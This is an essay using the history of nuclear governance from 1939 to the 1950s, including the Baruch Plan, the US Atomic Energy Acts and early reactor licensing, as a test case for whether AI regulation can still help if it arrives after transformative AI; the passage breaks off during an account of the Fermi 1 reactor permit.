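# Nuclear governance after 1945 as a test case for regulating AI after a capability threshold

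## The question, and how late each nuclear rule came

Nuclear governance is the body of laws, treaties and inspections that states use to control nuclear weapons, the materials for making them and civilian nuclear power. Almost all of its legally binding rules came after the bomb. The United States exploded the first nuclear device in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. The first American statute on atomic energy came about a year later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, took effect almost 25 years after Trinity.

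People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation have taken a close interest in this history. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, was a precedent for regulating technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts the episode with some scepticism in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

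Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive before the laws on AI apply. Would those laws still be worth having?

### The argument in four steps

Someone who finds hope in the nuclear record might reason like this:

1. Most binding rules on nuclear technology came after the first weapons.
2. Those rules still reduced the danger.
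3. AI is similar enough to nuclear technology for the comparison to hold.
4. So rules on AI can help even if they come late.

Step 1 is about dates and is the easiest to check, but Step 2 is a claim about causes, which is harder to establish. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes the small number mostly to choice rather than to international rules, because nearly all governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb. The same essay grants that international rules and pressure could make it harder for a state to get one. Law may therefore have worked by raising the costs that governments weighed, so both explanations can be partly right, though it is hard to say how much credit each deserves.

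Step 3 is the most disputed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the IAEA, together with the regime against chemical weapons, as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. A commentary of the same month, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), objects that the nuclear frame raises false expectations and draws attention away from rules for particular sectors. Hatz answers objections of this kind by arguing that the comparison can be useful without close similarity, since finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support step 3, because reasons why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can't show that what worked for uranium will work for AI.

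Even if the first three steps hold, the nuclear record can show at most that late rules can help, not how likely they are to help. There was only one nuclear age, and Hatz repeats earlier scholars' warnings that history provides no counterfactuals and that a single case supports few generalisations.

A rival reading of the same events is that they show the harm of regulating late. Klyman and Piliero (2024) give both readings in *AI and the A-bomb*. They credit the world with having prevented the use and spread of its deadliest weapons after inventing them, but end by observing that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a sequence they hope AI policy will not repeat. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school, likewise describes nuclear regulation as reactive. The early call for regulation that it cites, made by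 the physicist Alvin Weinberg before a Senate committee, dates from December 1945, four months after the bombings. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* draws the lesson that stability can take decades from the aftermath of the first strikes.

Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders they had to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people who built the early nuclear order thought they could not stop it. If she is right, a catastrophe does not reliably produce rules, so waiting for one before making rules looks even worse.

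The two readings rest on mostly the same facts but make different comparisons. The hopeful one compares late law with no law, while the gloomy one compares it with timely law, and both can be right. The first comparison matters to a legislator deciding whether to keep working on an AI law that may come too late, and the second to one deciding whether to hurry. The following sections test each step of the argument, first on the nuclear cases and then on AI.

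### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Physics limited what any nuclear rule could achieve. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) gives the clearest lay account of that physics, and one of the earliest. A board of consultants wrote it for the US State Department eight months after Trinity.

Nuclear energy comes from the nucleus, the core of the atom. The forces there are far stronger than those holding the outer electrons, which are what burning coal rearranges to release energy. In fission, a neutron (one of the particles that make up the nucleus) strikes a very heavy nucleus and splits it into lighter ones. The split releases energy and more neutrons, and if enough of those split other nuclei, a chain reaction begins. A reactor keeps the chain reaction steady and uses the heat, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled in a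 fraction of a second.

Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, which is somewhat more abundant, can also be made into a nuclear explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Barnard and colleagues took comfort from this, writing that protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

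Uranium ore takes a lot of processing to turn into a weapon. A bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and there are two ways to get it.

The enrichment route raises the share of uranium-235, the variety that splits readily. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of it, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment plants, which today mostly use fast-spinning centrifuges, use this difference in weight to concentrate the uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with a few per cent uranium-235, whereas weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and the same kind of machine can produce both.

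The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a chemical plant separates it out, a step called reprocessing.

A country that sets out to make electricity may acquire much of what it would need to make bombs, including uranium, trained staff and perhaps an enrichment plant or a reactor with plutonium building up in its fuel. Barnard and colleagues described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Without inspection, a promise not to build weapons would rest on each government's good faith, and inspection looked daunting. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, an older type of enrichment plant, would require 300 inspectors.

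Researchers disagree about how sharp the line between the two uses is. Klyman and Piliero think it is fairly sharp, because a power reactor can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, and they point to American agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep partners away from the risky steps. Röhrlich replies to arguments of this type that most crises over proliferation (the spread of the weapon to further states) centered on opposing views of where the line was. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A few steps are dangerous because of the physics, but governments had to negotiate whether a given state may own an enrichment plant and how far it may enrich.

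### How late each rule came

The Trinity test marks the capability threshold for nuclear weapons, the point at which someone first had a working weapon. A rule's lag is the time from that test until the rule took legal effect.

| Rule | Signed or adopted | Legal effect | Lag from 16 July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (government control of atomic energy) | 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947 | 1.5 years |
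| US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (private nuclear power under licence) | 1954 | 1954 | about 9 years |
| IAEA Statute (an international nuclear agency) | 23 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 12.0 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (no tests in the air, in space or under water) | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 18.2 years |
| NPT (no further nuclear-armed states) | 12 June 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 24.6 years |
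| Additional Protocol (wider access for IAEA inspectors) | 15 May 1997 | December 1997, for Australia | 52.4 years |

This list covers only the six main rules, but they fit step 1. Earlier efforts, before Trinity, mostly involved secrecy, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to get his colleagues to keep quiet about fission research.

The lag before the first act depends on whether one counts to its signing or to its taking effect. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, just over a year after the Trinity test, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime programme on 1 January 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*. The Nuclear Museum says the act also took effect that January, which adds five months to the lag. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a historian's note on the statute published by The President and the Bomb, describes nearly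 a year of drafts and negotiation in Congress before the signing.

International rules took far longer. Talks on a test ban opened in May 1955, almost ten years after Trinity. According to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, they lasted more than eight years because verification was technically hard and relations between East and West kept changing. Ratification then took about two months. The IAEA took less time once President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its *Statute* came into force less than four years later. In both cases, most of the delay came before anyone began to negotiate the rule that was eventually adopted. During that delay, in 1946, the United States proposed United Nations control of nuclear resources but failed to get it.

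RSIS argues that AI regulation, if done right, need not be this slow. The breakdown offers some support for that view, since one legislature passed a far-reaching statute in about a year. When a rule needed the consent of rivals, drafting was seldom the main cause of delay.

The lags in the last two rows do not hold for every state. The IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lists the treaty's adoption and entry into force, which were 21 months apart, and a state that joined later came under the treaty later. This matters even more for the Additional Protocol, because it is a model text that each state concludes separately. The IAEA's board adopted the model in May 1997, and Australia was the first to sign, on 23 September (IAEA, 1997). The Australian Government's regulations, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards)* (1997), give December as the month of legal effect.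 The lag of 52.4 years is therefore Australia's. States that followed have longer lags, and a state that never concluded a protocol has no lag to measure.

### Late for whom?

Every rule looks late when measured from Trinity, the date the first state acquired the bomb. Other states acquired it later, so a rule that comes too late for the first state can still reach others before they have anything to give up. The Soviet Union was the second state to acquire the bomb, on 29 August 1949 according to the *Chronology* of the American atomic programme, a little over four years after Trinity.

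The NPT, the clearest case, divides its members into two classes, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* (2024) explains. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, undertake to pursue disarmament. All other members agree not to acquire the weapon. A total of 191 states have joined, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty came after the five states already had the weapon, so it could only commit them to reducing what they had, but it reached nearly all the other members before they had started to build one.

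An early rule is of no use, however, if it does not bind the state in question. The American act of 1946 took effect more than two and a half years before the Soviet test but could not prevent it, because American law did not bind the Soviet Union. The NPT also failed to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at five, and there are now nine. For every nuclear rule, we therefore have to ask whom it bound and what those actors already had when it began to bind them.

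A rule can also be late for one use of a technology and early for another. Reactor licensing under the 1954 act came nine years after the bomb. But the US government had kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use during the 1940s, so there was no commercial power industry when Congress opened the field to private companies, and licensing was in place before the first commercial plant. One commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs. The separate regulator began work only on 19 January 1975, according to the National Archives' *War Department Press Release Announcing the Transfer of the Atomic Energy Program*, when the industry was already well established. The test ban was also late. By 1963 radioactive debris had reached every region of the world, and the treaty could prevent only the fallout from future tests.

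An AI law that applies "after transformative AI" could be late or early in any of these ways. It might come after the first company's system but before a rival's, or after the system itself but before its most dangerous uses. Much would depend on how much time passes between the first acquisition and later ones. For the bomb, that interval was four years, which was too short for any treaty to be agreed.

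## Attempts at control from 1939 to 1949 and the failure of the Baruch Plan

On 2 February 1939, more than six years before the Trinity test, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, to ask for secrecy about fission research. News of fission was only a few weeks old. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He saw that fission could make one possible if each split nucleus released more neutrons. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons turned out to exist.

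Szilard's own colleagues disagreed about withholding their results. Enrico Fermi thought they should publish, though he was willing to abide by a majority vote. That spring Szilard's group recruited Niels Bohr, the senior Danish physicist, and leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back their papers. According to Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter on the subject submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Physicists then continued to publish freely for about another year.

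In *Scientists with a secret*, published in Physics Today, the historian Spencer Weart finds that self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year after this first attempt. By then Europe was at war, which no doubt made it easier to ask scientists not to publish. Two national scientific bodies later announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, TIME reported, and the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it went from two issues a month to one. In 1946, according to APS News (2024), the army asked to relax the restrictions.

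The physicists' pact had no legal force, and one refusal was enough to stop it in 1939. Their later silence may still have done some good. Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, while German physicists trusted a misleading measurement of their own and gave up on graphite. It is hard to say how much this delayed Germany's bomb programme, which never got far.

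### Ore, allies and appeals

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the first agreement between governments, the Quebec Agreement, in August 1943. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. Neither Congress nor Parliament voted on it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years written partly with AI in mind, mentions a wartime agreement between the two leaders on atomic cooperation that even Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, did not know about. Truman ignored it once he found out.

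In 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, a secret body that bought up uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), claimed in December 1945 that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. The best ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which was so secret that it disappeared from maps, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The Trust's contracts bound only the sellers. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had already warned in September 1944 that the United States could not monopolise raw materials permanently, and the Soviet Union did find enough uranium.

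The Trust's idea of restricting materials was nevertheless better than Szilard's idea of withholding results, because physicists elsewhere can rediscover a withheld result but nobody can build a bomb without fissile material. Summerscales observes that later schemes against proliferation have all put restricting materials ahead of restricting knowledge.

Bohr opposed both secrecy and a monopoly. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race but did not explain how control would work, and he left out verification and raw materials. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill said that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

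Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried again in June 1945 with the Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement. They also warned that the bomb could not be kept secret for long and that other countries would have it within a few years.

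Of these efforts, only the Quebec Agreement and the Trust's contracts created commitments, and neither bound the Soviet Union. The Americans who drafted the postwar plans nevertheless started from the same premises as the appeals by Bohr and the Chicago scientists.

### The plan for international ownership

Serious planning began only after Hiroshima, partly because so few officials had known about the bomb project. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, proposed a covenant to the cabinet. The Soviet Union would refrain from developing atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Some in the cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. In November Bush drafted a more detailed plan in stages, which would begin with the exchange of scientific information, move on to inspection, and end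 with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses.

On 15 November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada issued the Three Nation Agreed Declaration, which called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, treats the declaration as the foundation of the diplomacy that followed. In Moscow the next month, the Soviet government accepted the commission so readily that it surprised the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes. Its one condition was that the commission answer to the UN Security Council on matters affecting security. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this mattered because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. The quarrel over the veto thus began half a year before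 the Baruch Plan. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

The United States still had no detailed proposal for international control. Secretary of State James Byrnes assigned the task of writing one to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, in part to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. The committee turned to a board of consultants, which wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, led the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the other members the physics and did most of the drafting. Byrnes received the report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, on 17 March 1946.

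The consultants' main conclusion was that inspection alone would fail. If every country could own enrichment plants and reactors as long as it used them for electricity, inspectors would have to continually check what each plant was doing, and any government that changed its mind could convert its plants to making bomb material.

They therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than national governments, should control the dangerous steps. It would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines and every plant that could make fissile material. It would also license and inspect the safer activities left to states, such as power reactors. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, explains that this would make verification easier, because if no government may have an enrichment plant, finding one proves a violation without anyone having to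 work out what the plant is for.

Mines came first because the consultants believed that good ore was rare enough to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it, which is one reason the IAEA received a much smaller role. The Authority would also do its own research, including research on weapons, because the consultants thought an agency that only enforced rules would fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers. A government might one day seize the plants on its territory, so the Authority would spread them among countries to prevent any country from being far ahead of the others if the system broke down.

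The report had several weaknesses. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope (a variety of the same element with a different weight) that would make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a determined state might get round this, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. Denaturing has never worked as they hoped. The report also left open what would happen to the existing American bombs, probably on purpose, since some of its potential supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted to hand them to the United Nations. It also set no date for the United States to stop making more.

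### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

On the day Byrnes received the report, Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the new commission. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he presented his own version on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a counter-proposal.

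| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main means of control | An international authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The same authority, with more room for private industry in mining and refining | A treaty bans making, holding and using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Late in the process, with no date | Once control is working | Within three months of the treaty's taking effect |
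| Penalties for violations | None named | Immediate and certain punishment | Left to each state's own law |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | No veto over punishment | Veto applies to all atomic matters |

The Department of Energy regards the rules on punishment as Baruch's one major change. The consultants had kept silent about enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, whereas Baruch wanted penalties that no great power could veto. Critics at the time, including Acheson, thought removing the veto added little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond with anything up to war whether or not it had a veto. Baruch found it hard to give way after telling the American public how important the point was.

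Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on the order of steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources and required nothing comparable from the United States at that stage. The United States could have taken the information, stopped the process and kept its bombs, which they call a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start.

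Gromyko's proposal was just as lopsided, but in the Soviet Union's favor. The United States would have destroyed its weapons first, and the parties would have discussed how to verify compliance only afterwards. In his June 1946 telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Moscow called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

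The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn of 1946. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using papers from Stalin's archive. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. The following month the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

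Soviet diplomats were blunter in private. That October one of them, A. A. Sobolev, told an aide to Baruch that the Soviet Union wanted to be free to pursue its own policies without any outside interference or control.

On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Gromyko presented a new control plan in June 1947, which TIME judged much like the old one. In May 1948 the commission admitted to a stalemate, and its talks stopped in November 1949.

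### Espionage and the end of the American monopoly

Neither side slowed its bomb programme while the diplomats talked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and decided to copy the American methods, about which he had good information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team on the Manhattan Project, was one of several people who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), Soviet intelligence also approached Bohr, and Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, reported on the approach to Stalin in 1945.

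The Soviet Union got help from Smyth's history as well as from spies. The United States published the history in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Groves, usually the strictest about secrecy, had supported publication. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem in the American plutonium reactors. Groves removed the mention from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the deletion.

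The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners. From late 1945 Groves had usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and an American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Bush and Conant had come much closer in 1944, when they wrote that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves was counting on the Trust's hold over uranium, which he treated as a state secret, so few people could argue with him. The cost of building a bomb was also a poor reason to expect a long monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe report Carl Shulman's calculation that the Soviet Union's annual output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

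This mistake affected the negotiations. American officials who expected a monopoly of ten or twenty years saw little reason to make concessions for an agreement in 1946. If they had known that the monopoly would last only three more years, they might have found the Baruch Plan's risks more acceptable. They might also have been more inclined to attack the Soviet Union. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and for a time even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence about the Soviet programme would have made a strike more likely, although at the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs and little idea where to aim them.

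### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that the American monopoly made any American offer look unequal. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process. Skobel'tsyn expected an international authority to be American in reality. Baruch's attitude did not help. He thought America could insist on its terms because, as Williams quotes him, "we've got it and they haven't". Oppenheimer later dismissed the plan as a negotiating position that could not have been the basis of an agreement. Wu also faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

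A more generous offer might still have failed. After his talk with Sobolev, Baruch's aide concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. He was relying on a single conversation, but his conclusion fits what historians have since learned about Stalin, who opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and did not seem to fear an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

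Gromyko explained, however, that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. His recollection therefore supports both explanations. Stalin may have refused because he wanted the bomb whatever happened, or because he saw no chance that the Americans would give up theirs. We can't tell which from the record of 1946, because nobody made him an offer that would have tested it. The inspection bodies he approved that November are the best evidence that he might have compromised. Holloway is doubtful. He thinks it made sense for Stalin to present a reasoned alternative while he built his bomb, and he warns that the careful attention in the cables does not show that Stalin thought agreement possible or even desirable.

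Secrecy and domestic politics also weakened support for international control in the United States. In February 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spies in Canada and the United States, possibly through a leak by Groves. Public support for international control fell sharply, as did support for civilian control of atomic energy at home. Many of the scientists who had campaigned for an international agreement spent much of that year fighting over the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

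These pressures help explain why American support was so weak and why Baruch was chosen to negotiate. They do less to explain the outcome, because even a united and well-informed American government would have needed Stalin's agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach much the same view. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and they doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. They see two obstacles as more fundamental than the personalities involved. Any transfer of control has to happen in stages, and each stage favours one side or the other. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where the Soviet facilities were, and so which targets to bomb. The changes they think might have produced an agreement were remote possibilities, such as a Soviet Union content with second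 place, rough equality of forces, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945.

Their other findings are more encouraging. They think it amazing that the debate went so far that the only country with the bomb officially proposed an arrangement for giving it up. Such a proposal would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. Both idealists and hard-headed officials supported it, but many of the officials had only a weak preference for it and dropped it at the first difficulty.

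Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to study how the people involved reasoned and reacted, and to put less weight on how it ended. That advice is in slight tension with their verdict that the plan was almost bound to fail. They also warn that they know far more about the American side than the Soviet one, which matters a great deal because one of the main explanations concerns Stalin's intentions. And they list differences from AI: private companies lead its development, much of the research is public, and there may be no disaster as plain as Hiroshima before negotiations begin. Summerscales, citing their study, reports a Los Alamos historian's conclusion that preventing an arms race takes a large international coalition acting in good faith. The events of 1946 are consistent with that conclusion,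 but because the attempt failed, they can't show what success would have required.

### Would agreement have been easier before the first test?

Bohr thought the time to talk was before anyone had a working bomb, and there are good reasons to agree. Before July 1945 the United States had no weapons to surrender, so the worst quarrel of 1946, over who should disarm or open up first, would have been milder. The two countries were still allies against Germany. Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima, and he might have found it easier to limit a small project than a large one. Stimson argued that trying to hide nuclear knowledge would only encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret.

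Telling Stalin would also have given away less than Churchill feared. American officials had been discovering Soviet atomic espionage since 1943. By 1945 secrecy was probably hiding the bomb more effectively from American planners, including Truman until he became president, than from Moscow.

However, most of what made radical proposals respectable in 1946 did not exist before the test. Public pressure led Truman to commit himself to international control in late 1945, but voters could not have pressed for control of a weapon they had never heard of. The United Nations had no charter until June 1945. Nobody had a detailed plan either. Bohr's memorandum described no machinery for control, and Stimson's early ideas included asking Stalin to liberalise his country in exchange for atomic information. Nor could anyone be sure that the bomb would work, which would have made it difficult to persuade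 a government at war to accept foreign inspectors. The physicists' pact of 1939 is also a discouraging precedent, because it required much less, from a small group of people who mostly knew one another, and one of them still refused.

A binding treaty therefore looks about as unlikely before Trinity as after it, though for different reasons. In 1944 hardly anyone who could have negotiated one knew enough to do so, and by 1946 the United States had the weapon and the Soviet Union was racing to build it. Roosevelt and Churchill could have taken Bohr's modest first step early by telling the Soviet Union about the project, but they rejected the idea even though they would have given up little.

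## US atomic law from state monopoly in 1946 to reactor licensing

In the summer of 1946, while Baruch and Gromyko argued at the United Nations, Congress was finishing a law that made a single public body the owner of nearly every plant in the country that could produce fissile material. The law did for the United States much of what the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed for the world. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

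### The monopoly of 1946

Five civilians ran the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call the arrangement a virtual government monopoly. Both were staff historians at the agency that now regulates American reactors, though they often criticize the AEC, its predecessor.

The AEC owned all fissile material. Companies could work for the commission under contract, but none could build a reactor as a business. Section 11 of the act barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation.

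In the opening findings of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress declared that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that the law would need revision from time to time.

The sharpest fight was over military or civilian control. An earlier bill, which Bush, Conant and Groves supported, would have given military officers a large role. The final act put civilians in charge of the laboratories, the fissile material and, at first, the bombs. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces held nearly every weapon in the stockpile, as The President and the Bomb recounts, though they still needed presidential authority to use one. The act contained no rule on how a president should make that decision.

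An early version of the bill had a section on spreading information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. By the time Truman signed the bill, after the spy scandal of February 1946, a section on controlling information had replaced it. The new section created a legal category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. An official normally has to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it, unless the AEC released it. Lawyers later called this doctrine "born secret".

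The rule made no exception for allies, so the act cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed people and technology to the Manhattan Project on the understanding that they would share in the results. Because the Quebec Agreement was secret, most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. It might well have built one anyway, since ministers also wanted the bomb for Britain's standing. But the case shows that the new secrecy could do little about knowledge that had already spread, such as what British physicists had learned at Los Alamos. Congress let the United States share weapons information with Britain again in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

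### Reactors under licence

By 1954 the cold war, which had justified the monopoly, had become a reason to end it. American officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first and win over countries short of energy. An AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race", and that December Eisenhower promised in his Atoms for Peace speech to turn the technology to civilian use. Walker and Wellock report that forecasters at the time expected nuclear power to become important eventually but saw no immediate need for reactors.

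The Atomic Energy Act of 30 August 1954 opened much of the technical data to industry and let private companies own reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel and lent it to operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The AEC now had to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

Licensing took two steps:

1. *Construction permit.* The company described the site, the plans for building and running the plant, and its safety features. The AEC's staff reviewed the application, and so did a panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The commissioners then decided. The company had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public", but it did not need a final design.
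2. *Operating licence.* Once the company had built the plant, the AEC checked whether it fully met the safety requirements. Only then could the company load fuel.

The AEC split the decision because engineers did not yet know how radiation would change the materials inside a reactor, how long metals would last there or how to limit exposure after a large accident. Proposals to license AI face the same problem of incomplete knowledge. Several reactor types were competing, so the AEC could not write one set of standards and judged each application separately. If it had refused all permits until research had settled these questions, nobody would have built anything. Letting companies start gave the AEC time to find the answers and order changes. Its officials admitted that this approach was open to dispute. The obvious drawback was that by the second step a company would have spent a fortune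 on a plant that the AEC might have to reject.

The AEC also worried about regulating too much. In 1955, commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new technology at birth.

Licensing at least came before the industry. Only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants by August 1955, and only six sizeable power reactors had started up by 1962. But the AEC's handling of a reactor near Detroit raised doubts almost at once about how good the licensing system was.

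### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a type meant to produce more fissile material than it consumes. Engineers had far less experience with breeders than with the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's safety advisers reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". They recommended more experiments and doubted that the group could answer their questions on its proposed schedule.

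Outsiders learned of this only because two commissioners talked. In June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was trying to persuade a sceptical congressman that private industry was making progress. He said the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although his agency was still reviewing the application. The next day Murray, who was arguing for research money, disclosed what the advisers had concluded. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked for their report. The AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also refused the governor of Michigan's request for a copy.

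The AEC's staff was more optimistic than the advisers, because the company had agreed to carry out tests. On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to it. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety. But he thought that the chances of resolving the questions were very good and that waiting might delay an important programme.

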